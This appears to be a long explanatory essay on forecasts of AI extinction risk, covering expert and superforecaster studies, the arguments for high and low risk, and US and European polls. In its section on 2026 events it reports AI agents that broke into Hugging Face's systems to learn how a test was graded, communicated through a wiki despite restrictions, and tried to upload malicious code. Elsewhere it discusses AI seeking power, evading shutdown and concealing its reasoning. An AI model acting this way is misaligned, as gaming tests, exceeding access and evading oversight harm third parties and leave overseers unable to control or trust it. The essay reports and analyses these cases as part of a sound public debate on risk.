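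The fivefold difference doesn't mean that slowing AI down would divide the risk by five. The blogger Scott Alexander uses an election to explain the general problem in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026). A bad economy may help the Democrats to win and then continue after they take office. The forecast "If the Democrats win, the economy will probably be bad" would then be correct without showing that they had harmed the economy. Similarly, a world with rapid AI progress may also be one in which companies race each other and governments regulate little, and some of the extra danger may come from the racing and light regulation. The institute claims only that its scenarios partially identify the risk that rapid progress adds.

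### The error in the panel's first report

The institute asked the panelists what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best match for what had happened. The panelists never estimated the probability of the rapid scenario itself, which a reader would need in order to weight the scenarios. The panel's first report, in November 2025, nevertheless gave 23% as the average expert's probability of that scenario by 2030.

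Yarrow Bouchard raised the problem in a forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), and compared the survey's question to asking what share of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted. Almost all of them will give the same answer, so the expected share is a poor guide to anyone's probability of an eruption.

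The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (2025), calculated how far a panelist's probability for an outcome can be from the share of the panel she expects to choose it. In an example adapted from titotal's, a panelist sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. On average, she should expect 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%, of the panel to choose "rapid".

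By December 2, 2025, the institute had corrected its wording to say that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" progress was rapid. It defended the question, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. The mistake affected one question of 18, and titotal accepted that it did not invalidate the rest of the report. But at least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and others probably did too, so even the corrected figure is hard to interpret. The 2026 catastrophe forecasts don't have this flaw, because the institute asked for those probabilities directly.

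The panel's later forecasts better indicate how likely experts thought the rapid scenario was. In spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The institute defined AGI as affordable AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work. If the panel did agree, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would do so by 2039. Together, these imply about a 20% chance by 2039. The rapid scenario also requires physical skills, and it would have to happen nine years earlier, so the typical expert must have thought it rather unlikely.

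### The record on AI progress

Experts may be wrong about the speed of progress, and recently they have underestimated it. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), a writer who sits on the institute's panel, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

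| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
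| When AI solves an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median AI researcher, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most of the panel's, so the typical panelist was further off. The 2054 date comes from AI Impacts' 2024 survey, so some of that survey's results have been published after all. Other groups' forecasts about mathematics were little better. The median expert on the panel had given a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. In the summer of 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, leading human and AI forecasters still gave only a 5% chance of a solution that year.

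Forecasts made in spring 2026 became outdated just as quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a skilled person needs. The median expert said 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey had closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

AI abilities tend to rise together, so some forecasting researchers whom Alexander consulted think it fairer to count these failures as one large mistake about the speed of progress between 2022 and 2026, after which forecasts may do better. Others suspect the method is at fault. Good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little, and that habit may fail in a field where a few broad trends have been a better guide than past frequency.

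On either reading, the rapid scenario deserves more weight than the panel's own timelines gave it. Parts of the slow scenario already look out of date. In the institute's 2025 description of that scenario, AI would rarely find new solutions to difficult problems even in 2030, but by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. However, the evidence that forecasters underestimated AI comes mostly from mathematics, software and sales. There is much less evidence about robots, which are also part of the rapid scenario.

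Forecasts of AI's effects on the wider world have held up better. Todd agreed with most forecasters that AI would not have large effects on economic output or employment by now, and it hasn't. A forecast of catastrophe depends on AI both improving very fast and transforming the world. Hanania argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* (2026) that people who predicted the fast improvement were right, but that this doesn't vindicate those who predicted the transformation.

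### Why short-term accuracy says little about extinction

The most accurate forecasters in the 2022 tournament did not agree about extinction, so their record does not settle how likely it is. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions with their estimates of long-term risks and found that the correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

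Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had warned before the tournament began that such contests suit this subject badly, because feedback comes slowly and short-term events that stand in for long-term outcomes are hard to find. Forecasters also have no past rate of human extinction to start from. The mechanical rule that nothing will change, which individual forecasters failed to beat, would put the chance of extinction at zero every year and would be right every year until extinction happened.

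Humanity's survival to 2100 would be only weak evidence about which group of forecasters was right. In 2022, the superforecasters gave a 99.62% chance that AI would not have caused extinction by then, and the AI experts gave 97%. Survival would therefore favour the superforecasters by a factor of 99.62 ÷ 97, or about 1.03. Someone who began by thinking the two groups equally likely to be right would then favour the superforecasters by 50.7% to 49.3%.

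The short-term record is relevant to one part of the question, how soon very capable AI will arrive. After the tournament, many participants also gave forecasts that assumed AGI by 2070. Hadshar reports that, among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% under that assumption, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. Superforecasters who now accept that they underestimated AI should therefore, by their own reasoning, be several times more worried than they were in 2022. Their estimate would still be only a sixth of the experts' under the same assumption, so most of the disagreement is about what very capable AI would do once it existed.

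## Why informed people disagree

Superforecasters and AI experts disagree widely about the danger even when both assume that AGI will arrive. Three studies only partly support the simplest explanation, that one side doesn't know the other's arguments.

### Tools and agents

In Field's survey, 111 AI experts, about 10% of those invited, rated nine statements on a five-point scale. The statements came from objections that AI researchers had raised in 42 earlier interviews.

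| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own | 37% |
| People can always turn off an AI system that behaves badly | 35% |

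The first figure is 78% in the paper's abstract. The 77% and the 43% add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the experts agreed with both statements. A researcher can consistently take a risk seriously and think that others exaggerate it.

The answers formed two clusters. Experts who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think future systems would have no goals of their own, an off switch would always work, and people overstate the risk. They also wanted AGI sooner. Experts who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself and wanted more caution. These beliefs are correlated, but many experts hold a mixture.

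Field also tested how well the experts knew some concepts from AI safety research. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the idea that systems with very different final goals would pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. Among experts who knew the concept of scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI as it becomes more capable than its supervisors, 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

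Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research, but the link between the two doesn't show which side is right. Worried people have more reason to read about safety, and people who find the first arguments weak may stop reading, so their opinions could determine how familiar they are with the research. The most concerned experts also knew slightly less about machine learning, which a sceptic could cite as evidence that worry comes from not understanding how AI works. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risk overstated was also weak, at −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

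Safety researchers made up only about 9% of the sample. Their average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that just seven of them rated the statements. They agreed far less than the others that the risk is overstated, averaging 1.6 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry.

If people are sceptical because they don't know the arguments, teaching them the arguments should make them less sceptical. Field gave each expert a short passage to read, chosen at random from three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article. None of the passages changed opinions by a statistically significant amount, but a few minutes of reading is a weak test of whether knowing the arguments reduces scepticism.

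### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much stronger test in April and May 2023, with the 22 people it had recruited because they disagreed about AI risk. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that half the participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other half were concerned about AI, and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, had recommended many of them.

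The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued on an online forum and held a one-to-one call every two weeks in which each had to summarise the other's view. They also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts the most.

| Median forecast | Concerned group | Sceptics |
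|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

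Even the small changes in forecasts had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4. By the end, each side could state the other's best arguments much as the other side would, so ignorance of the arguments was not the main cause of disagreement among these 22 people.

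The sceptics also took the risk seriously. One wrote that a 1% risk was high, and over a thousand years the two groups expected similar amounts of harm. The study counted as existential catastrophe only extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion for a million years. The sceptics' 0.12% estimate therefore excludes permanent disempowerment in a world that stays populous and rich.

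Both groups expected AI to surpass people at most economically relevant work this century. They disagreed about how long it would then take AI to become far superior, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everybody and how well society would respond.

Events before 2030 were unlikely to settle much of this disagreement. One of the most useful questions for narrowing it was whether the evaluation group METR, or a similar body, would conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. If it happened, the median sceptic would raise their forecast of catastrophe tenfold, to 1%, while the median concerned participant's forecast would stay at 25%. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would be expected to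 narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

Of the questions due to be settled by 2030, the most informative for both groups was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would be influenced by other superforecasters, and the concerned group by researchers who work on aligning AI with human intentions.

The groups also reasoned from different starting points. Sceptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theory. The concerned group began with what happened to less intelligent species, such as large mammals on most continents, after humans arrived. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims were extraordinary. For the sceptics, it was the claim that AI would kill everybody. For the concerned group,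 it was the claim that people would go on living safely beside something smarter than themselves.

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that a case is probably not good enough if it can't persuade careful forecasters. This argument has some merit, but the institute had chosen these forecasters because their estimates were already below 1%.

### An hour at Harvard

Kestin and Soares tested a much shorter exposure on a very different group, the audience of Soares's book talk in March 2026. The event lasted about an hour. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end.

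The rise in the median estimate from about 50% to about 70% overstates the change. People answered by choosing a range, and the median moved from the 40–60% range to the next one up. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 54 chose the same range again, 29 a higher one and six a lower one.

Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

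The audience was self-selected, and only about half of the roughly 180 attendees are in the matched sample. They answered straight after the event, when some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted. Soares also co-wrote the study. Its results can't show how the wider public would react, or whether a sceptic's talk would have moved newcomers just as far in the other direction.

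Among Field's experts, those more familiar with the subject were more worried. In this audience, familiarity and worry were unrelated before the talk, and afterwards the people who knew the subject best were somewhat less worried than the rest. The most likely explanation is that hearing the arguments for the first time can change people's minds, but those who already know them have mostly settled on a view.

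### The argument for high risk

People who know the same arguments but still disagree must be rejecting different premises. *Why They Disagree* sorts these premises into definitions, facts, causes and moral judgements. The main dispute over extinction is about causes, specifically what very capable AI would do and what people could do about it.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, are the best-known scientists who think the risk is high. In 2024 they and 23 colleagues warned in the journal *Science* that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems. The argument runs roughly as follows:

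1. Companies will build AI that surpasses people at nearly all important tasks and acts on its own.
2. Nobody knows how to make sure that such systems have goals compatible with human interests, so some will not.
3. A system with conflicting goals will seek power and resources, and people will fail to stop it.
4. Once it has that power, it will kill people or permanently disempower them.

Conclusion: there is a serious chance of an existential catastrophe.

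*The Economics of p(doom)* gives several reasons for the second premise. High intelligence can be combined with any goal, so a highly intelligent system won't necessarily have good goals. People can't state exactly what they value, and a system that pursues an imperfect measure of it may ruin the things they care about. Training may also give a system a different goal from the one its designers intended. And if a system can take control, its designers have to get its goals right the first time.

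For the third premise, the same paper adds that people may hand over power willingly. A company can cut costs by letting AI make decisions, and its competitors then have to do the same or lose business.

Hinton has since looked for a solution that does not depend on people staying in charge. In August 2025 he told a conference in Las Vegas that developers should try to give AI something like maternal instincts, because a baby controlling its mother is the only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

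Sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study focused on the second and third premises. They accepted that dangerous goals are possible but saw no good reason to think them likely. They argued that deception and violence have drawbacks for the system using them, that AI learns from human data and may absorb human values, and that a system indifferent to people would have no obvious reason to hunt down everyone. The concerned group answered that a system can imitate people throughout training without sharing their motives, then behave very differently in a new situation. It added that such a system might also destroy humanity as a side effect of using the Earth's resources.

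Moderate disagreements about each premise can produce an enormous gap at the end. Both groups gave about 90% to something like the first premise. Suppose the concerned group gave each of the other three a 61% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, and the sceptics gave each 11%. Their forecasts would be:

- concerned group: 0.88 × 0.61 × 0.61 × 0.61 = 20%
- sceptics: 0.90 × 0.11 × 0.11 × 0.11 = 0.12%

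The participants did not give these intermediate figures, but the calculation shows how estimates that differ by a factor of five or six at each step can lead to final estimates that differ by a factor of more than 160.

The concerned group objected to multiplying the probabilities of each step to disaster. In their view, survival, rather than disaster, requires a long series of things to go right, so the burden of proof should fall on those who expect survival.

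### The arguments for low risk

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the most influential alternative in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world but remained under human control. They developed the argument in September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents had escaped their developers' restrictions. As Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, now present it, together with the original essay, it has three main premises:

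1. A new capability changes the world only as people and institutions adopt it, which takes decades.
2. Dangerous behaviour becomes visible while AI systems are still too weak to do serious harm, so society has time to react.
3. Methods of controlling AI agents can keep up with their abilities if companies and governments invest enough.

Conclusion: people can keep AI under control by dealing with specific dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, without drastic measures against superintelligence.

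In a 2026 interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan called existential threats a valid thing to worry about and said he was glad that people study them. But in a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, he and Kapoor argue that drastic measures would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, because its likely harms, such as inequality, would then resemble those of earlier technologies.

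The best reply is to dispute the first premise. Hospitals and banks adopt new tools slowly because they have rules, old equipment and staff to retrain, but criminal groups and AI agents that have escaped from a test don't have to wait for any of that. AI companies also run their most capable systems internally before any customer has adopted them. Against the second premise, people who work on AI safety expect later systems to be better at concealing their reasoning, so weak systems that are easy to catch may be a poor guide to strong ones.

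Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, put his p(doom) below 1% in 2023. He argues that language models can't lead to human-level intelligence because they learn mainly from text and lack a sound model of the physical world. He also argues that AI systems that do reach that level will have the goals their designers give them, since the wish to dominate comes from evolution rather than from intelligence itself. In his view, designers can therefore build in limits and improve them step by step, as engineers did with aircraft. In November 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta, where he had been chief AI scientist, to found a company that works on AI that models the physical world.

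The strongest reply to LeCun is that a machine could seek power without wishing to dominate. If it has a goal and can predict that more access or computing power would help achieve it, it has a reason to take them. LeCun's answer depends on designers being able to specify limits that hold, which Bengio and Hinton doubt.

Each side also attributes the other's view to its motives. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay appeals to people mainly because they want it to be true. The commenter who sided with the superforecasters pointed out that people who warn of extinction would, if right, be among the most important in history. Both may be correct about some people, but neither addresses the premises of the other side's argument. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) more usefully observe, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal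 technology*, that people with contradictory worldviews can each find their own worldview self-evident.

### The argument from present harms

Some critics think the debate about extinction is a distraction. One of Field's respondents wrote that the most pressing risk was unethical use of AI by corporations. Another named slow harms that accumulate, such as fake news that destroys a shared view of the world and automation that increases inequality. These critics argue that such harms are already hurting people, while extinction is speculative, so lawmakers and researchers should spend their limited time and money on present harms first.

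The second premise is a weaker reason for delay than it seems. A small chance of a vast loss can justify a large effort, and one sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's study thought a 1% chance that AI would kill 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. *The Economics of p(doom)* also presents a model in which even a low probability of extinction justifies substantial spending on safety, across a wide range of parameter values.

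The two concerns also compete less than the argument assumes. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, many researchers worried about misinformation and also saw some risk of extinction. Some remedies address both concerns. Making companies liable for what their agents do, as Kapoor and Narayanan propose, gives them a reason to prevent both ordinary damage and loss of control. But a regulator with a small staff still has to choose which cases to take first, and forecasts can't determine how much weight to give living victims compared with possible future ones.

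### Which premises the events of 2025 and 2026 affect

Recent progress most clearly supports the first premise of the high-risk argument. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. When 42% of the experts called AGI too far away to worry about, AI had not yet solved famous open problems in mathematics or learned to carry out long tasks alone. That objection is now much weaker, and so is LeCun's doubt about how far systems built on language models can go.

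But this progress does little to settle the dispute between the two groups of forecasters. In 2023, they estimated the chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. The median sceptic put it at 20% and the median concerned participant at 10%. If it happened, the sceptics' estimate of catastrophe would rise from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's would fall slightly.

The loss-of-control incidents of 2026 matter more, because they bear on the second and third premises. In the best-known case, hundreds of OpenAI's agents gained internet access during a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems to find out how the test was graded. Among other OpenAI agents, some used an old wiki site to communicate with each other despite restrictions, and others attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code.

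Many AI safety researchers took this as evidence that alignment is failing. Many security specialists blamed the company for neglecting basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but add that controlling more capable agents remains unsolved. They also admit that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test AI, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity.

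They still think the incidents support their second premise, because the agents were bad at hiding their tracks, the harm was fairly small, and the public reaction was fierce. This is fair for the agents that people caught. But an agent that hid successfully would not appear in the record, so we can't tell from the incidents how often that happens.

On balance, the incidents strengthen the claim that developers can't reliably make agents respect limits. The agents' only goal seems to have been a good score, which also supports the reply to LeCun. People did stop these agents, so it is still unclear whether they would fail to stop a more capable system. By the sceptics' own account, even a striking incident would change their views only a little. In 2023 they estimated the chance that, by 2030, a developer would try to disable an expensive AI system after it had sought power, for example by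 hacking without instructions. The median sceptic put that chance at 5% and, if it happened, would have put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%.

Narayanan and Kapoor's premise about slow adoption depends partly on whether AI can speed up its own development. In *At a glance*, they describe two case studies from August 2026 as early evidence that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. But agents carry out a growing share of the research at leading companies under human supervision. If they come to need much less supervision, the most capable systems could improve quickly inside a few companies, even if everyone else adopts them slowly.

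Nothing that happened in these two years tests the fourth premise, that an AI system with lasting power over people would kill or permanently disempower them.

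## What the public thinks

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and most are at least somewhat worried that it could threaten human survival. Far fewer think that outcome is likely, and very few name AI among the issues that matter most to them.

The Associated Press and the research centre NORC polled US adults from September 24 to 28, 2026. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said the pace was "about right" and 8% said it was "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

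In the same week, a Quinnipiac University Poll asked 1,202 adults, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" According to the poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all.

Americans also tend to view AI in general negatively. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys for the website Our World in Data and found more negative than positive answers in every one. The margin depends on the answers people can choose from. When the Pew Research Center included "equally concerned and excited" as an option, 37% chose it, while 52% were more concerned and 9% more excited. When the polling firm Ipsos asked whether AI was good or bad for society, almost everyone chose one or the other,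 and 57% said bad.

Roser used only surveys that recruit people at random. Some other online panels, including YouGov's, let anyone sign up, and a few members answer carelessly or as a joke. One poll of such a panel found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but Pew asked a random sample the same question and found 3%. Careless answers inflate rare opinions the most, so small percentages from such panels need more caution than large ones.

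### Being concerned and thinking it likely

Quinnipiac asked people about their concern, but Roser restates its 73% as the share of Americans who "believe there is a risk" that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Most of them probably do believe that, but concern doesn't show how likely they think it is. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand may be very concerned because everyone would die, while someone who thinks extinction is likely may feel too resigned to worry. The words "could potentially" in the question also make it easy to express concern.

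Three other polls from 2026 asked more directly about the size of the risk. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports one by the research firm Public First for Politico. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports another by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports the third, a poll of registered voters for the magazine The Argument.

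| Answer | Share | Poll | Dates (2026) | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac | September 24–27 | 1,202 adults |
| At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% | Politico | September 13–15 | 2,064 adults |
| High risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% | ABC, Post and Ipsos | October 9–13 | 2,545 adults |
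| Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% | The Argument | May 29–June 3 | 3,008 registered voters |
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | Politico | September 13–15 | 2,064 adults |

The share falls from 73% to 17% as the answer becomes stronger. Differences in dates and samples explain some of this, but not the gap between the two Politico figures, which come from the same respondents. Even the stronger answers can't be converted into a p(doom), because "high risk" has no fixed meaning. A person might reasonably use it for a 5% chance of extinction, since few people would board an aircraft with a 5% chance of crashing.

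### Worry and priority

A worry that people express when a pollster asks about it may have little influence on how they vote. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters listed AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction from AI was likely but didn't list AI, and only about 2% both thought it likely and listed AI. Most of those who listed AI must therefore have had other reasons, perhaps jobs. The poll was taken before the public warnings of September 2026, and AI may rank higher now.

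AI also ranks low when people compare possible causes of extinction. In YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*, people in several Western countries chose up to three of the most likely causes from a list. Between 9% and 16% chose robots or AI, while 53% to 65% chose nuclear war. When YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 Americans a similar question in August 2025, 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. These answers show how people rank the causes, but not how dangerous they think AI is.

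People also rank extinction below other harms from AI. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs and 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions, compared with 33% for extinction. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. The researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 ranked their concerns similarly.

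Some people may give extinction low priority because they feel they can do nothing about it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned the film *Terminator*, in which machines kill people, but said he could not control where AI was going. People can more easily oppose a local data centre, and in the ABC poll 72% opposed building one in their community.

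### Change since 2023

Two organisations, Pew and YouGov, have repeated a question often enough to show a trend. Since 2021, Pew has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults in April 2023 how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and has asked about the subject several times since.

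| Year | More concerned than excited (Pew) | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | not asked |
| 2022 | 38% | not asked |
| 2023 | 52% | 46% in April, 43% in November |
| 2024 | 51% | 36% in November and December |
| 2025 | 50% | 37% in March, 43% in June |
| 2026 | 52% | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |

Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) shows that nearly all of the increase in concern came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT became widely known. Concern about extinction, by contrast, fell ten points between April 2023 and the end of 2024, to 36% (MarketingProfs, *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*), but had recovered by June 2025 (YouGov, 2025).

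Other surveys show attitudes toward AI getting worse after 2023. In December 2025, 63% of registered voters were extremely or very concerned about AI, up seven points from two years earlier, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to nearly 40% in 2026, in polls by Gallup and Bentley University. These results are compatible with Pew's flat trend, because a person who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 would give Pew the same answer after becoming much more worried.

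The warnings from company leaders, staff and scientists in September 2026 had little visible effect on general attitudes toward AI. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put that share at 63% in February, and the Associated Press found 64% in late September. In March, 55% told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 53% said so in September, a difference well within the margin of error.

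The warnings may have made existing worries more serious. YouGov reported rising concern in the United States in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which covers a poll from September 18 to 21, and in Britain that month in *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. Answers to questions about pace can't show this change, because someone who moves from mild unease to alarm still says "too fast".

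### Party, age, sex and use of AI

Fear of extinction from AI has become more partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction.

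A similar gap seems to have opened over the pace of AI. In late May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that the figures were 76% and 54% in the Associated Press poll four months later. Different pollsters ran the two surveys, so their methods may explain part of the change. But President Trump had called the warnings a hoax and opposed a slowdown, and some Republicans may have followed his lead.

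The parties are still closer on AI than on many subjects. In Politico's poll, 17% of each side's 2024 voters thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. In Pew's, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI. CBS News, in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), concluded from a September survey of 2,051 adults that views did not closely follow age or party. People who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other ways.

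Young adults used to be less worried about AI than older adults, but they have caught up. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited in June 2026, the first majority in that age group. Young adults may even have become more likely than older adults to say AI is moving too fast. In January 2026, Fox News found that voters aged 65 and over were more likely to say this than those under 30. In the Associated Press poll in September, 70% of adults under 30 said it, compared with 60% of those aged 60 and over.

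Women are more cautious about AI than men. In Fox's December poll, they were more likely to want slow, careful development. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) describes a nine-country survey in which men were more positive about AI in every country. Dessewffy suggests that women may be more negative because they suffer more from deepfakes and harassment that uses AI. If so, the gap has more to do with present harms than with fear of extinction.

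Using AI does not seem to reassure people. Voters under 30 are three times as likely as those over 65 to use AI every month, yet their concern rose by 13 points in two years, nearly twice the national increase. In YouGov's 2024 poll, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all respondents. Neither result shows that use or knowledge causes worry, because young people also face the weakest prospects for entry-level jobs, and people who are already alarmed may read more about AI.

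### Other countries

Politico's poll covered Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain as well as the United States, with more than 2,000 people in each. Depending on the country, 55% to 65% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the results. On average, 12% thought it almost certain, but the American figure was unusually high at 17%. Between 22% and 33% thought the risk very low or non-existent.

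In France, 62.3% of people saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité* (Loupia, 2026). Only Germans and Spaniards were clearly less worried than the other nationalities. In Britain, the share of people who called AI a top threat to human survival had risen ten points in 2023, even before the latest warnings, according to YouGov (2023), which had been asking the question for six years.

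Continental Europeans are less hostile to AI in general than Americans and Britons. In the survey Dessewffy describes, 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI was already harming society, compared with 35% in continental Europe. That is partly because many Europeans are undecided. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, between 41% and 45% gave a neutral answer or said they didn't know whether AI was good or bad.

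Ipsos made the widest comparison, covering 32 countries in *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*. People in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Ipsos also found that Americans were more pessimistic than people in most of the other countries about AI's effects on disinformation and jobs (*Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, 2026). Gallup found a related pattern, the "Paradox of the Worried West", in which people in rich countries with many daily users of AI tended to fear more for the future (Gault, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, 2026). However, people who are nervous about AI may be thinking mainly about work rather than large-scale risk.

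### How the description of a policy changes support

Support for slowing AI down can look like a bare plurality or an overwhelming majority, depending on what the pollster sets against it.

| Option offered to Americans | Support | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Require companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows AI down | 86% | Quinnipiac, September 2026 |
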